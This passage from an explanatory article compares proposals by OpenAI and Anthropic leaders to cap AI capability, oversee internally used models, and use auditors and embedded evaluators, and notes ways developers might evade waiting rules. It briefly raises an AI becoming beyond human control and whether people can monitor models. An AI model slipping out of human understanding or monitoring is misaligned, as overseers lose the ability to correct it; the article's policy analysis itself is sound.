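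It is hard to say how large a step is without knowing the lowest possible score. If that score were 0.60, going from OpenAI's 0.76 to the 0.68 where Pachocki expects new abilities would remove half of the remaining error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only 17%.

Outsiders cannot check the scores either, because OpenAI measures them on a private sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Microsoft's head of AI that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki also did not propose a number for the first limit. Reuters noted that he left open who would verify the safety milestone, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence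 Metric* (2026).

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on this in a statement on 30 November. They want to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, with society able to raise the limit as safety improves and people become more capable. They argue that even an AI with exactly the right goals could be beyond human control if people could not understand it. They also want developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can monitor the models.

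A human-level system is about as capable as a person, so a limit on superintelligence might not restrict the system itself, but it would restrict what the developer could use the system to build. That addresses the danger in the AI Futures essay if developers keep to the limit. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the statement gives governments no specific role and does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

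Amodei published his own proposal a few hours earlier. He wants a law because he thinks one company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everybody. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he had called for mandatory tests of models' ability to automate AI research. The new plan covers internal use much more directly. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. They could also stop a developer from passing certain levels of capability until its safety measures had improved to match.

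He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a developer could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Safety work would be exempt. If the wait applied to every new model, a developer could go through at most four to six rounds of this a year, however fast the AI worked. Anthropic has tried a 14-day wait, which would allow about 26 rounds a year.

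The wait could also give a developer a strong reason to sell the system straight away, if it had passed its tests. For two or three months the developer could not use the system for what is probably its most valuable internal purpose, which would free up chips for serving customers. Selling at that point comes close to the AI Futures author's preference for releasing such models before using them for research.

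A developer might get round the rule by making many small improvements, none of them counting as "much more capable". It could also describe ordinary research as safety work, since both involve writing code and running experiments. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this criticism of Anthropic's 14-day rule. Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company can verify when it had originally planned to train the model. Anthropic did disclose a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

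| Proposal | When it applies | Effect on a system trained but never sold | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Before training passes an agreed level | None if the system is below that level | Developers, by agreement |
| Altman and Brockman | Before each new level of capability | Limits the successors it could help to build | Developers, by agreement |
| Amodei | When training or internal use begins | Risk assessment, a possible ban, and a wait before it builds a successor | Regulators, by law |

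None of the three proposes to stop development. Amodei thinks a full pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A bill from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a ban might still let a developer keep and use a human-level system.

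### The White House accord and outside evaluators

For now, much of the oversight of internal systems depends on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. An auditor could examine a system that the company never offered for sale, if the company allowed it.

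Embedded evaluators might learn more than auditors because they work inside the company. Amodei proposed them in September, and Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give them access similar to an employee's. They would check how a company trains its models as well as the finished models, so they could find a problem before a model was ready for release. Under Amodei's plan, they could report what they found but could not order the company to stop using a model.

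According to thezvi, the companies have not fully kept this promise because they also want to protect their trade secrets. Their concern is understandable, since an evaluator who moved to a rival would take valuable knowledge along. But evaluators would most need to see the methods an AI uses to improve its successor, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.
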